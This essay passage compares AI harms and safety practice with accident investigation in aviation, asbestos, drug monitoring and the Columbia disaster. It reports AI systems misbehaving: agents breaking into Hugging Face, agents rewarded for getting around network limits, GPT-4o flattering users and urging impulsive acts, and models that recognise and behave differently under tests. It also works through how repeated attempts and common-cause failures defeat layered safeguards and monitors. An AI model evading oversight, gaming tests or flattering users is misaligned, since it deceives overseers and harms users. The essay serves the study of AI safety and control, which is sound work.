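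Senator Ed Markey has introduced a bill to create a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that could subpoena witnesses. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company that hosts models and datasets, so the board might first have to show that the July attack fell within its authority.

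## Harms that arrive late or cannot be traced

An accident board like the one in Senator Markey's bill would know where to begin with a break-in, which has a victim, a date and usually a server log. Investigators would have much less to work with for many other harms from AI. Some appear long after the decision that caused them (delay), some consist of many small losses with no single event (diffusion), and some cannot be traced to a particular system (weak attribution). People often conflate these properties, but a harm can have any one of them without the others.

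Suppose a coding model writes a faulty login page for a hospital, and a criminal discovers the fault two years later. The harm comes late, but it happens on a particular day, and the hospital's software records may well show which model wrote the page.

Kroll and colleagues give a good example of diffuse harm, caused by a model for choosing which American patients should get extra care. The model used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had spent far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias and still missed this. No patient had anything resembling an accident, and someone who missed out on extra care could hardly have known it. The pattern showed up only in comparisons between large groups of patients, but once it was found, it was clear which model was responsible.

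The harm from fraud is often immediate but hard to trace. A pensioner may lose her savings to a phone scam in one afternoon, but the caller's script could have come from any of a dozen models or from a person. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar difficulty in medicine. When a doctor makes a decision after reading a model's advice, it is hard to say how much the model contributed to a mistake.

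An AI agent's break-in can be quick and traceable. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, hit identifiable servers over a few days and left a detailed record. A driverless taxi hitting a cyclist is similarly quick and traceable. The objection that AI harms are too slow and too hard to trace for accident investigation therefore applies to some harms, but not to those recently in the news.

### What an accident inquiry needs

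International rules define an aircraft accident as one that happens between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time the last one gets off, and they count a death as a fatal injury only if it comes within thirty days. Because of these limits, investigators know which wreckage to guard and which crew to interview, but the same limits would make no sense for a disease. Without a bounded event, nothing prompts an inquiry, and investigators can't work backwards from the harm because they don't know which of thousands of unremarkable days to examine. They have to compare people who used a product with similar people who did not, which takes different skills, different data and much more time.

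Investigators must also be able to reconstruct how the harm came about, even if it had several causes. Otherwise they can recommend little more than greater care. Kroll and colleagues compare the 2008 financial crisis to Challenger, as another failure to see risk building up. The crisis was much harder to investigate. The commission Congress created to explain it published its report in 2011 with two separate dissents, because its members could not agree on the cause.

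An inquiry also needs an identifiable operator. After an accident, a regulator can order an airline to hand over its maintenance records, and the airline can fix its other aircraft. If a fraudster could have used any of a dozen models, including some that anyone can download, each developer can truthfully say that nothing ties the loss to its product, so investigators have nobody to question or send recommendations to.

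These gaps affect the method of investigation more than the organizational lessons. A company that punishes people for reporting bad news will miss a slow harm at least as easily as a sudden one.

### When harm is slower than the release cycle

Delay is most troublesome when a product changes faster than the harm appears. Suppose a developer releases a new model every 3 months and a certain harm takes 12 months to surface. By the time anyone sees the first case, the developer will have released four successors to the first faulty model. If the fault lies in a shared training method, all four probably have it.

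Suppose the developer then needs only three months to find the cause, and fixes it in the release of 1 April. By then people have been using faulty models for 15 months. Those who started last will show no harm for another year, so the final cases will appear 27 months after the original release.

The number of successors is roughly the lag divided by the release interval. If a harm surfaced within two weeks, the first model would not yet have any successors, and frequent releases might even help, because the company could replace the model quickly. A three-month release interval is realistic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, in just under a year.

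Delay also makes a harm harder to trace to a particular model. Someone who is harmed after a year of daily use may have talked to four different models by then, perhaps all under one product name.

### Asbestos

The asbestos industry had the same problem over decades. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* (2001) begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who warned about the dust in 1898. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient from an asbestos factory. The man had said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in his room when he started, but nobody checked his story. Murray added that, from what he had heard, factories were now taking more care over the dust, so the disease was less likely.

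Others repeated Murray's argument for most of the century. Asbestos diseases take between 10 and 40 years to develop, so whenever evidence arrived about past exposure, the industry could reply that dust levels were now much lower. Nobody could test that reply for another few decades, and by then the levels had usually fallen again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". If an AI model's harms took 12 months to appear and its developer released a new model every 3 months, the developer could sincerely reply each time that its current model was safer, and that model would always be too new for anyone to check the claim.

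A harm that arrives late can still be easy to trace if it is otherwise rare. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, but it is very rare in people who were never exposed. In 1960 researchers in South Africa reported that 45 of 47 patients had a history of contact with asbestos, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Lung cancer was harder to trace because smoking also causes it. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Partly because of the confusion with smoking, the British government took another thirty years to accept lung cancer from asbestos as grounds for compensation. Most of the slow harms that people blame on AI, such as fraud, bad advice, delusions and insecure software,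 look more like lung cancer, since all of them were common before chatbots.

Latency does not explain all of the delay in controlling asbestos. A study in 1930 found lung disease in 66 per cent of workers with at least twenty years in the industry. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Directors of Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, tried to suppress Doll's results. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, a century after Deane's warning.

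The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from 14 cases, including asbestos, in 2001 and repeated them in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The lessons include paying for long-term monitoring, listening to people without formal expertise, keeping regulators independent, and acting once there are "reasonable grounds for concern". The agency also looked for cases in which governments restricted something that turned out to be harmless, and found them "few and far between".

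That finding deserves some caution. One adviser on the choice of cases was the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by Irving Selikoff, one of the doctors who established the dangers of asbestos. It is also hard to prove that something was safe after a government has restricted it early. For AI, the advice on monitoring is the easiest to accept, because long-term records are useful whether or not the early warnings prove right.

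### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. For most of them the effect was probably no worse than an undeserved compliment, and the accident was spread across many conversations.

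OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting it to score higher. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

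OpenAI's tests of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release checks measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the positive test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

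The numbers were good partly because OpenAI collected them too early. A thumbs-up records how a user feels on reading an answer. If the answer encourages her to quit her job or stop taking a medicine, the harm comes later, when nobody is asking her for a rating. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ratings also come only from people who are still using the product. Gee and Greenberg call a similar mistake the "pensioners' party fallacy". Workers at asbestos plants would cite the healthy retired colleagues they saw at the annual party as evidence that the work was safe, overlooking those who had died.

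OpenAI watched early use for two days and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It promised to treat personality, deception and made-up answers as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It planned a trial phase with volunteers before some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The GPT-5 safety report, published that August, did include sycophancy results. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a tester's impression can now block a launch.

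Willison (2025), a programmer's blog post, compares OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update to a good report on a service outage. The comparison is apt because OpenAI investigated the release, which had a date, a known operator and a cause that its engineers could at least begin to reconstruct. OpenAI did not investigate the harm, and its account gives no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an essay on the episode, points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the update, and asks how often this happens, which OpenAI could not learn by rolling back the update. The flattery was also blatant enough for OpenAI to notice within a weekend, and a milder version might have passed the same tests and remained in use.

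### Medicines after approval

Drug regulators assume that they will miss some side effects before a medicine goes on sale, so they keep collecting reports for as long as it is sold. A new medicine may reach the market after trials on a few thousand people. With 3,000 patients, there is only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes 1 person in 10,000. Lasser and colleagues (2002) examined the 548 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1975 and 1999. Of these, 56 later left the market or acquired a boxed warning, the most serious kind, about a newly discovered danger. About half of these changes came more than seven years after approval.

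Reports from doctors work well for detecting unusual side effects, but badly when the side effect is an illness that many people get anyway. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Many patients were older people with arthritis, some of whom would have had heart attacks without the drug, so no doctor could tell from one case whether Vioxx was to blame. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo.

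A frontier developer is in some ways better placed than Merck was to detect late harms. An A/B test can assign users at random, as a drug trial does, and include far more people. OpenAI's test failed mainly because it measured whether users liked the answers. A developer could keep a small random group on an older model for a year, and later ask both groups about their debts, sleep or friendships. The developer would need their consent, and many people would reasonably refuse to tell a technology company this.

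The harder problem is that AI models change much faster than drugs or aircraft. Five years of patient records on Vioxx described one product, but five years of records on an AI model would cover about 26 versions if it were updated as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

The FDA also turns thousands of scattered cases into a dated decision, such as a new warning, that a company cannot easily ignore. This gives a diffuse harm the bounded event it otherwise lacks, and no agency yet does it for AI. The FDA has not always done this smoothly. The Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007) describes press reports of tension between the staff who reviewed drugs before approval and those who monitored them afterwards, and of a workplace that sidelined dissenters on safety. Some tension is probably unavoidable, since a late warning suggests that the original approval missed something. At a frontier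 developer, the people who review a model before release and those who monitor it afterwards all work for the company that sells it.

### How drug companies learn and forget

Because the FDA's decisions have dates, researchers can study what a company does after a serious error. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed a theory from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and tested it on drug companies. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. A serious error could be a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or the FDA's refusal to approve a new drug.

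After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The researchers interpret this as a shift in attention from innovation to safety. The effect then weakened, and companies gradually returned to the activities that led to later errors. The researchers attribute this forgetting to staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, investors and long periods without problems. Polidoro says "there was no single data point in our entire sample" to support the idea that a company can focus equally on innovation and safety.

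Patents and trials are indirect measures of attention. A company may also run more trials after a warning because the regulator wants them, and it would stop the extra testing once it had answered the regulator's questions.

A later study of drug and medical device recalls seems to conflict with the finding by Haunschild and colleagues. One of its researchers told the Gies College of Business (2024) that companies with broad patent portfolios and investments in research learn better from recalls. Both findings could be right, because Haunschild and colleagues followed how companies changed over time, while the recall study compared more innovative companies with less innovative ones. A company with a large research budget could learn more from an error than its rivals do and still lose the lesson after a few years without another error.

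Forgetting a lesson is especially dangerous when harm is slow to appear, because the lesson may still be needed after the people who learned it have gone. Gee and Greenberg report that by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The industry later forgot this caution, and asbestos claims did enormous damage to American insurers in the 1990s.

It is unclear how fast a frontier developer would forget what it learned from an error. In a simulation described in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, Liu and Triantis found that a slow response to one error affects how well a company learns from later ones, but they used no new data. Broekema's *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (2025) still aims to encourage research on the subject. If OpenAI's promises about sycophancy follow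 the drug-company pattern, they will be most at risk once tests have found no problems for a long time and the people who remember April 2025 have left.

### A crash or a slow poison

Drug monitoring is a better model than air-crash investigation for harms that spread through millions of conversations, even though it works poorly for products that change every few months. But the harm many AI researchers fear most would be sudden. If a model escaped its developer's control and did irreversible damage, the event would be more like a plane crash.

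Kierans and colleagues take roughly this view, comparing a takeover by a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) to a reactor meltdown. They acknowledge a critic's point that nuclear weapons involve "discrete catastrophic events" unlike anything in AI, and reply that they are comparing AI to civilian power stations. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, since a meltdown is also a discrete event. They also concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison.

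The objection is right about the limits of monitoring. A drug regulator accepts that some patients will be harmed before it learns of a side effect, because it can then change the label or withdraw the drug. That approach makes no sense if the first case might be so severe that no one could investigate another. A developer facing that risk needs defences that prevent the first case, and nuclear and aviation engineers know more about those than the FDA does.

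A sudden disaster can develop over years, as the Nimrod crash did. Kierans and colleagues worry that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods to help build their successors, with less and less human oversight. Each step could be too small to count as an incident, and regulators outside the company would see none of them. To detect the gradual loss of oversight, someone would have to keep a long-term record of measures such as how many permissions the agents have and how much of their work a person still reads, starting well before any accident.

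## A hazard that can react to its safeguards

A developer that cannot tolerate even one accident of a certain kind must have safeguards that work the first time they are needed. Older industries usually install several, one behind another. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, lists engineered defences such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons and pilots, and procedures. He compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving.

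Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes the holes as opening and closing "at random", and thinks the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Reason might have put it less strongly, because he thought the same circumstances tend to provoke the same mistakes in different people. But neither describes a hazard that looks for the holes. Fuel leaking inside a Nimrod might or might not reach the hot duct, but it could not learn how to get there.

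### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that more layers would always help. After the accident at Three Mile Island, he developed normal accident theory, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes critically. The theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, which leaves little time to step in.

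Perrow held that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. He concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident would be extremely serious. A large run of AI agents plausibly has both properties, because hundreds of agents may share services that their designers thought were separate, and the agents act faster than anyone can read their output.

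Extra safeguards can make a system less safe, since each adds a part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, also points to Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

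Dulac and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but find the conclusion too pessimistic. They say the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, meaning backups that take over when something fails. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling.

Perrow's theory, like Reason's picture, doesn't account for a hazard that can react to its safeguards. A complex plant may confuse its operators, but it has no intent to, and the events in a normal accident combine by chance.

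### When the hazard has a goal

How badly this assumption fails depends on the AI system. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is much like a faulty instrument. It may repeat the error many times, but it does not select pharmacists who are likely to miss it.

An agent with a goal can respond to a safeguard by trying something else. It can do this without malice, and without even knowing that the obstacle is a safeguard. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were mostly trying to pass a test, and the limits on their network access were in the way. An agent whose task is blocked may find within hours a hole in a safeguard that nobody would have found by accident in years of ordinary use.

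Training can also lead models to exploit gaps in their safeguards, even if no model plans to. For example, it rewarded some of OpenAI's agents for getting around their limits. Bacteria in a hospital adapt in a similar way when antibiotics kill the susceptible ones and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

The contrast with older industries is less sharp than it looks, because their workers also have goals. Dulac and colleagues note that even nuclear plant operators regularly modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons such as workload. A warehouse worker who wedges open a fire door because he carries boxes through it all day is working around a safeguard. At Chernobyl, according to Reason, the operators broke the plant's rules and switched off one safety system after another, so chance had little to do with the holes in the plant's defenses lining up.

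Accident investigators therefore know about deliberate rule-breaking. But the warehouse worker usually stops at the first convenient shortcut, and he would be in danger himself if the building caught fire. An AI agent may try thousands of ways around a safeguard, share what it learns with other agents, and lose nothing if an attempt goes badly.

### Three barriers and a million attempts

Suppose a developer puts three barriers between an agent and the internet, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations often multiply failure rates that somebody has merely asserted, and get a false sense of control from the tiny result.

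Now drop the assumption that the barriers fail independently. Say that 10 per cent of failures have a common cause that disables all three barriers at once, such as a shared password or a bad software update. The probability becomes:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

That is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the original figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the common cause, so a fourth barrier with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Reducing the share of common-cause failures from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would lower the risk to about one in 10,000. When Perneger asked 85 people who said they knew Reason's model how to make a system safer, 89 per cent chose plugging a hole and 32 per cent chose adding a layer. He counted both answers as correct, but with numbers like these, plugging a hole reduces the risk more than adding a layer, provided the hole is one that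 all the layers share.

It is not unusual for a single cause to disable several redundant parts. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight out of Miami because mechanics had left the sealing rings off their oil plugs. The managers who launched Challenger relied partly on a second O-ring to hold if the first failed, but the first O-ring's failure led the second to fail too.

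Software written by different people can also share weaknesses. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had programmers at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran a million tests on them. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer that uses one AI model to monitor another should expect the two to share some weaknesses, especially if it trained both on similar data.

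Both probabilities so far describe a single attempt. Go back to the best case, one in a million, and let an agent try a million times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

The barriers are as good as before, and only the assumption of a single attempt has been dropped. A million attempts is also less than it sounds, because a group of about 700 agents, as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face, would reach it with roughly 1,430 attempts each.

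The calculation still assumes that attempts are independent. If an agent can tackle the barriers one at a time, and each stays open once it has failed, it needs on average 100 attempts per barrier, or 300 in all instead of a million. Dependence between attempts can also help the developer. If the only hole is one that the agent cannot find, later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first.

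Failed attempts can also give an agent away, whereas a leaking pipe does not reveal itself by failing to start a fire. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that stops the run. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt would then succeed before the alarm in only about one run in 10,000, however long the run might otherwise last. This holds only if the alarm does stop the run. These numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would struggle to estimate any of them, but they suggest that a dependable way to stop a run can be more useful than another passive barrier.

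### Tests that a model can recognize

An AI model may be able to tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. An engineer who bends an aircraft wing until it breaks does not have to consider this possibility, but AI developers now do.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones. These scores measure how well a model recognizes tests when asked, and a model may not consider the question unprompted. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may not resemble any developer's traffic.

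Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI reportedly saw the rate of such statements rise from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise at Anthropic from 20 per cent to 80 per cent over the training of its Sonnet 4.5 model. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show that one company has a bigger problem. Both probably understate how often models recognize tests, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

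It is much less clear how often recognizing a test changes what a model does. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, looked at hazardous tasks where the researchers could read the model's reasoning. Models appeared to suspect a test in 19 per cent of episodes that called for a single response, but in only 6 per cent of those where they kept receiving feedback from the robot. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24 per cent of the episodes where it appeared to suspect a test were unsafe, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Two other open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction.

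This may not mean that suspicion made the models behave better. The most blatant hazards may also look most like tests, and a model might refuse those anyway. Overall, suspicion did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be the right answer in a test, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. Li and colleagues add that a model may behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

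Suppose, though, that recognizing a test really does lower a model's rate of unsafe behaviour from 39 to 24 per cent. If the model recognized one test in five, its measured rate would be 36 per cent, close to the true 39. If a later version recognized four in five, the measured rate would be 27 per cent. The developer might easily credit its safety training for the improvement, although the model would be just as dangerous in use.

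Running more tests of the same kind would not help, because a longer clean record lowers the upper limit on a model's failure rate only in conditions that the model may have taken for a test. Li and colleagues call the validity of such results "conditional" and want developers to publish a measure of how recognizable each test is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

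Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits of AI companies partly by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest grade, and they do not think the two highest grades are feasible yet. A developer could grade tests of its models in the same way, and most of those tests would probably get a low grade at present.

The car industry has had a similar problem. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars. Developers can similarly monitor their models in ordinary use, which works well for frequent misbehaviour but not for harms that they have to prevent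 the first time. Investigators could also look for Volkswagen's cheating software in the code, because engineers had written it deliberately. Evaluation awareness can arise in a model without anyone programming it, so there may be nothing comparable to find.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash", so aviation doesn't really teach us to trust a passed test. They criticize safety cases for frontier models for relying too heavily on evidence gathered around release. Evaluation awareness strengthens this criticism, because a decision to leave a dangerous capability out of a model works whether or not the model recognizes its tests.

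### Fields that already assume an opponent

Security engineers have always had to plan for attackers who study their defences. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. An AI developer applying the same principle would assume that a model may know how its safeguards work, particularly if the company has published a description of them.

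At nuclear plants, safety engineers prepare for failures such as cracked pipes, while security staff prepare for attackers, who may have help from an employee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the guards with mock assaults at least once every three years. Safety and security can conflict, since a door that lets workers escape a fire may also let an intruder in. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. An AI developer that hires only safety engineers from a nuclear plant might therefore miss the staff who know most about opponents.

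Leveson's systems approach, which Dulac and colleagues set out, comes from safety engineering but does not depend on failures being random. Kroll and colleagues draw on it when they reject the Swiss cheese picture. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, probably crashed although its parts worked as specified. Its legs sent a stray signal when they unfolded, and the software, as designed, treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. An engineer using the systems approach asks what could leave the spacecraft in the air with its engines off, and how to prevent it. That question applies whether the cause is a stray signal or an agent, and Leveson and William Young later extended the approach to security.

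None of these fields has much experience of a company whose own product may be the opponent. The closest comparison is a disloyal employee. Unlike most employers, though, a developer in effect makes its agent better at evading security every few months, because the training that makes it better at solving problems also makes it better at finding gaps. The developer also has commercial reasons to give the agent more access, and its staff may find it odd to treat something they built and use every day as a suspect. But the developer can copy the agent and test it a thousand times, which an employer cannot do with an employee. Some researchers now study whether safeguards would hold even if a model were trying to get round them, an approach called "AI control", and the UK AI Security Institute has sketched a safety case on that basis.

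Security engineering also has a worse record than aviation. Large companies with competent security teams get hacked regularly, so a developer can adopt the field's assumption of an opponent with more confidence than its remedies. Nuclear plants have suffered few serious attacks, but this is limited evidence that their defenses work, because there have been few serious attempts.

Common causes, which can defeat several safeguards at once, and tight coupling both matter more when the hazard is an opponent. An agent searching for weaknesses is likely to find a common cause that chance might expose once in ten years, and tight coupling gives staff less time to respond when it does. Air traffic controllers loosen coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting what passes between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A developer could similarly give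 each group of agents its own services and remove connections that a task does not need. This makes agents less useful in some ways. But removing a connection also removes any weaknesses in it, whereas a list of five safeguards in a safety report is weak evidence of safety until somebody has checked how many of them depend on the same password, supplier or model.

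## Safety work as research and as operational control

Frontier developers use the term "safety work" for both operational control and research, which are very different jobs. Finding out which of a developer's safeguards depend on the same password is operational control, and an engineer could probably do it in a week. Finding out how much models change their behaviour when they recognize a test is research, which could take years and may produce an answer of little use.

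Research produces knowledge, but it is uncertain when that knowledge will arrive and how useful it will be. Operational control keeps a known hazard within known limits. The people doing it have day-to-day authority over a running system, and they decide what it may do, watch it and stop it if necessary. A rough way to tell the two kinds of work apart is to imagine that everyone doing a job stays home for a week. If the job is control, the company becomes less safe within a day, whereas a pause in research leaves the models as safe as they were and loses at most a week of progress.

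### Sorting a developer's safety tasks

Alignment research and interpretability are research in this sense. Alignment research is the search for ways to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internal calculations. Access permissions, agent monitoring and the authority to stop a training run are operational control.

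Evaluations involve both research and operational control. Designing a test for a danger that nobody has measured before is research, and it may fail. Running a fixed test on every new model, and blocking the release if the score is too high, is control. Tests become less useful as models learn to recognize them or gain abilities the tests don't cover, so a developer that runs last year's tests on schedule is keeping up the control work but neglecting the research.

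Jobs can also change from research to control, and back. If interpretability researchers found a reliable internal sign that a model was deceiving its users, engineers could build an alarm around it, and whoever answered the alarm would be doing control work. If the alarm kept going off for reasons nobody understood, someone would have to return to research.

Safety research can itself be a hazard that needs controlling. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an evaluation. The Chernobyl disaster began with a safety test. Kroll and colleagues describe how the plant delayed the test for many hours to keep supplying power to factories trying to meet end-of-quarter quotas. The delay created a dangerous condition that the late shift did not recognize.

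### Does cutting research remove a barrier?

The inquiries into Nimrod and Texas City dealt mostly with operational control. If a refinery dismisses its inspectors, a corroded pipe they would have found next month stays in service. Closing an AI developer's interpretability team removes no such barrier, because nobody was relying on that team to restrain a model. So it seems that accident lessons apply little to research cuts, and that a developer could even become safer by moving money from research to monitoring.

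This argument is reasonable in the short term, but it assumes that somebody already knows the right limits. The US Navy's reactor programme, Naval Reactors, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident when the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined it. The programme is responsible for research and design as well as operation. The fleet runs the reactors day to day within limits that an independent division of the programme sets, and the programme records the reasons for every technical requirement. Sailors on watch don't need to do research because other people did it before the submarine left port.

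A frontier developer's limits rest on much newer evidence. A rule might let an agent use the internet as long as a second model reads its output. That rule may have been tested on only one pair of models, and the next agent may be better at hiding what it is doing. If research stops, the rule stays in place, but the evidence that it is strong enough goes out of date.

The same people may do both safety research and operational control. If only the interpretability researchers can make sense of a strange transcript, closing their team also leaves the night staff with no one to call for help with it, and the organization chart would not show that dependence.

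Cutting research can do great harm without anyone noticing. For example, a developer might need a new way to supervise its agents in 24 months, when its models will be able to defeat the present one. If the research will take between 12 and 36 months, with every duration in that range equally likely, the developer has a 50 per cent chance of being ready. Starting six months late leaves 18 months for the research and reduces the chance to 25 per cent. Nothing goes wrong during those six months, so there is no incident to report. The chance also falls to 25 per cent if the research starts on time but the models arrive six months early. Real research may also never find an answer, in which case the delay makes no difference.

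### Columbia and the operational shuttle

NASA's experience suggests that mistaking a research problem for a control problem can help cause an accident. On 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed describing the shuttle as operational when it was still developmental among the accident's organizational causes. An operational vehicle, such as an airliner, does the same job repeatedly in conditions its designers understand. A developmental vehicle is still partly an experiment, so an odd reading may be the first sign of an unknown problem.

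The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) notes that the Challenger inquiry had already suggested that managers might have forgotten the shuttle was in a research and development phase. After Challenger, NASA stopped comparing the shuttle to a commercial aircraft but kept planning as if it could fly on roughly any date NASA set.

NASA's leaders distinguished research from operations, but they wrongly classed the space shuttle as operations. In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and complained that the programme was still in a "quasi-development mode" that cost too much. It advised NASA to freeze the design, supervise contractors less and shrink the safety organization, and believed that none of this would reduce safety. NASA's independent safety panel replied that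 calling the shuttle "mature" suggested complacency, and that it might never be mature enough to freeze completely. NASA went ahead and handed much of the work to a single contractor. Its administrator, Daniel Goldin, wanted the agency to concentrate on research and development and leave repetitive operations to others.

The mistake was less obvious at the time. In November 1996 the same safety panel reviewed the new contract and concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.

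By the time of the Columbia accident, foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Diane Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that the experimental nature of the shuttle helped hide the danger. Many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so neither the eroded seals on Challenger nor the foam on Columbia stood out as a warning. Asking AI developers to treat their models as experiments raises the same difficulty, because people who expect surprises can get used to them.

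Before the Columbia accident, NASA had cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half, but it still had launch rules and inspections. It had not answered the research question of whether foam could break a wing. The accident investigation board criticized NASA for relying on past success instead of testing why parts did not perform as specified. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel, a kind of test NASA could have run years earlier, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

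The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued in *Implications for the Future of Human Space Flight* (2003) that people should regard all human space flight as a developmental activity, still far from routine, but it did not conclude that NASA should stop flying. A frontier developer is in a more extreme position than NASA was, because millions of people use its product every day and the product changes every few months. It cannot finish the research before operations begin, so it has to keep investigating odd behaviour while it serves its customers.

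### What high reliability research found

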